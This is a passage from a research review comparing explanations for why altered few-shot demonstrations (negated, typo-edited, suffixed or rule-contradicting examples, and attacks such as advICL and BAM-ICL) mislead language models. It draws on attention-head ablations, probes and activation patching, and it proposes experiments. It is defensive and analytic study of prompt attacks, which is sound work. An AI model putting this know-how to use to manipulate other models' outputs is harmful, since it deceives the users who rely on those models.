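This is the best evidence for their account. Replacing clean demonstrations with edited ones raised accuracy for 11 of the 15 models, lowered it for three and left one unchanged. Llama-2-7B handled negated sentences well without demonstrations, but ordinary demonstrations cut its accuracy on them by almost half. Either kind of demonstration can therefore mislead a model about the other kind of query, so there is nothing especially damaging about the edited text.

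Gemma-4-2B and Qwen3.5-2B showed the opposite effect, which the account doesn't predict. When all demonstrations were edited, Qwen3.5-2B answered 92% of ordinary queries correctly but got 84% of negated ones wrong. Both figures are consistent with the model relying on words such as "wonderful" and ignoring "can't", but it is unclear why negated demonstrations would encourage this.

### The order of the edited demonstrations

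Qiu and colleagues also varied where the edited demonstrations stood. With 28 of 32 edited, accuracy on ordinary queries was:

| Position of the edited demonstrations | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.9 | 88.5 | 93.1 |
| First | 70.1 | 85.2 | 93.6 |
| Middle | 61.0 | 91.8 | 98.2 |
| Last, next to the query | 58.1 | 92.8 | 98.9 |

The paper concludes that smaller models are especially sensitive to the most recent demonstrations. Its results for Llama-2-7B support this, but the edited demonstrations did the most harm on Llama-3.1-8B when they came first, and the least harm on Qwen2.5-3B when they came last.

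Qiu and colleagues use their own attention map to explain the pattern on Llama-2-7B. Both models in the map attend strongly to demonstrations near the query, and the larger one gives more weight to the four clean demonstrations at the start. Zhou and colleagues had used a map with most of the attention at the front to explain why clean demonstrations there protect a model. The two papers use attention to explain opposite position effects. Both may be right about their own examples, but because the explanation can fit opposite results, it needs a test that could show it to be wrong.

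### Logic and math problems

The changes in the other two tasks are closer to ordinary perturbations because they don't alter the correct answers. In the logic problems, Qiu and colleagues added irrelevant facts to eight demonstrations and shuffled the premises. In the math problems, they added irrelevant numbers to 16 demonstrations.

The effects on logic were small. On the hardest problems, editing all eight demonstrations lowered accuracy from 57.8% to 51.9% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 74.5% to 67.6% on Qwen2.5-14B. Gemma-4-31B lost 1.3 points and Qwen3.5-27B lost half a point. Accuracy hardly fell on the easiest problems. It often varied by one to four points between the five runs, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. Most models still did better with the edited demonstrations than with none.

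Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell much more on the complex math problems, from 50.5% to 28.2%. Llama-2-13B was unaffected, and the 70B model improved slightly. This is strong evidence that demonstrations with correct, unchanged answers can mislead a weak model, though again the edits are much larger than typos.

### One demonstration that contradicts the rest

Jiao and colleagues studied what happens when one demonstration follows a different rule from the others. In one of their two tasks, a question mark stands for plus, minus or times, and the model has to work out which from examples such as "8 ? 6 = 14". The altered example uses another operation, such as "7 ? 2 = 5". In the other task, invented words stand for colors and objects, and one example gives the wrong color.

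In tests of four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, one wrong example lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by up to 58. Accuracy still fell when the prompt also contained seven correct examples. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) proved that one altered example can force a simplified transformer trained on linear regression to produce any output, because the model doesn't discard outliers.

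When the wrong example changed a correct answer on the arithmetic task, the new answer followed the planted rule 81% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 71% on Llama-3.2-3B. Choosing randomly between the two wrong operators would give about 50%.

Jiao and colleagues then looked inside the models with two tools. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact from the hidden states, here whether a given rule appears in the demonstrations. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show which word the model would predict from that layer. The probes detected both rules in the early and middle layers, while the logit lens showed clear preferences only in late layers. In one of these late layers, the correct rule had a probability of 0.62 and the wrong one 0.00 when all the examples were clean, compared with 0.52 and 0.30 when one example was wrong.

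The researchers conclude that the model first encodes both rules and later selects one. The probe results add little support, because the researchers trained the probes to detect a rule even when only one of four demonstrations followed it. A positive reading therefore shows that information about the rule is present, but not whether the model uses it. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) also distinguishes information that a probe can detect from information that affects the model's behavior.

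Jiao and colleagues looked for two kinds of attention head. "Vulnerability heads", mostly in early and middle layers, attend strongly to one position and change their output a lot when the example there is wrong. "Susceptible heads", mostly in late layers, lose much of their preference for the correct rule. When the prompt contained a wrong example, switching off five to ten heads of either kind usually improved accuracy, while switching off random heads lowered it. The largest relative gain was 11%, which would raise a model's accuracy from 60% to about 67%. On Qwen3-4B, no gain reached 2%. These heads therefore contribute to the failure but account for only part of it.

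They also found that the attention weight a head gave to a demonstration was only weakly related to how much the head's output changed when that demonstration became wrong, which is relevant to the attention account.

### Does conflict explain attacks that keep labels correct?

The study applies most directly to demonstrations that have become wrong, such as BAM-ICL's reversed reviews, and less directly to those with typos, which are still correct. Jiao and colleagues also chose tasks that models could barely do without demonstrations. Sentiment classification differs because a model that classifies reviews well without demonstrations can use its own knowledge to counter a bad example.

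Results from Qiu and colleagues are evidence against the explanation that a correct demonstration might act like a wrong one because the model misreads it. For example, if a model overlooked "can't" in "I can't say that this film is wonderful", the label "negative" would seem wrong. But Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which lost the most accuracy on ordinary queries, each classified 93.6% of the edited sentences correctly without demonstrations. Qwen2.5-3B classified only 45.5% of them correctly, yet its accuracy on ordinary queries fell by less than 5 points.

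The harm to these models was also greatest when all 32 demonstrations were edited and no longer disagreed with one another. If conflict between demonstrations caused the harm, it should have been greatest when only some of them were edited. The demonstrations could still conflict with what the model learned in training, but that is a different explanation, close to the shifted-evidence one.

### Where the explanations agree and differ

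Harm usually grows with the share of altered demonstrations, clean demonstrations often reduce it, and the position of demonstrations in the prompt matters. These findings do little to decide between the three accounts, because all three can explain much of what researchers have observed.

The accounts differ more on which wrong answer the model should give. If the demonstrations conflict, errors should follow the rule that the altered one suggests. If the evidence has shifted, errors should follow the pattern that the edited demonstrations share. The diverted-attention account predicts only that the query matters less. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) showed that labels can also outweigh the query, as accuracy fell to 12% or less when every demonstration had the same label.

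None of these explanations shows how advICL made the model label a footballer as an artist. The edits followed no obvious pattern that would favor "Artist", and nothing suggests that "Rievr" received much attention.

Such cases may involve no special mechanism. Every token in the prompt slightly affects the probabilities, and a search that tries hundreds of edits can keep the few that happen to shift them in the direction the attacker wants. This would also explain why advICL's edits lose most of their effect on other queries and other models. GGI's suffixes and the negated demonstrations work on many queries, so their effects are more likely to have a general explanation.

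### How to separate them

A useful experiment would pair each prompt in which an attack flipped the answer with its clean version, keeping the query the same. Liu used such pairs for activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. In the small model Pythia-1B, copying the attention outputs of three layers from a normal prompt into one with identical labels restored 98% of the lost probability.

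Researchers could copy the attention weights and the information the heads read, separately, from a run on the clean prompt into a run on the altered one. If the clean weights restored the correct answer with the altered text still in place, that would be good evidence that the attack diverts attention. If only the clean information restored it, the harm would come mainly from what the altered tokens contribute. Researchers would need to copy at many positions, because a suffix's effect may already have spread to the labels and text after it. Both prompts would also need the same number of tokens, so the clean prompt should include a harmless suffix as long as the attack's.

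Researchers could test the other accounts by changing the prompt. If the harm comes from shifted evidence, adding the same kind of typo or suffix to the query should undo some of it. If it comes from conflict between demonstrations, altering all of them alike should do less harm than altering half.

The most important control would be edits that the search tried and rejected, which are the same size as the successful ones and appear in the same demonstrations. If the rejected edits draw as much attention and disturb the hidden states as much, neither effect is enough to explain why the successful edits changed the answer.
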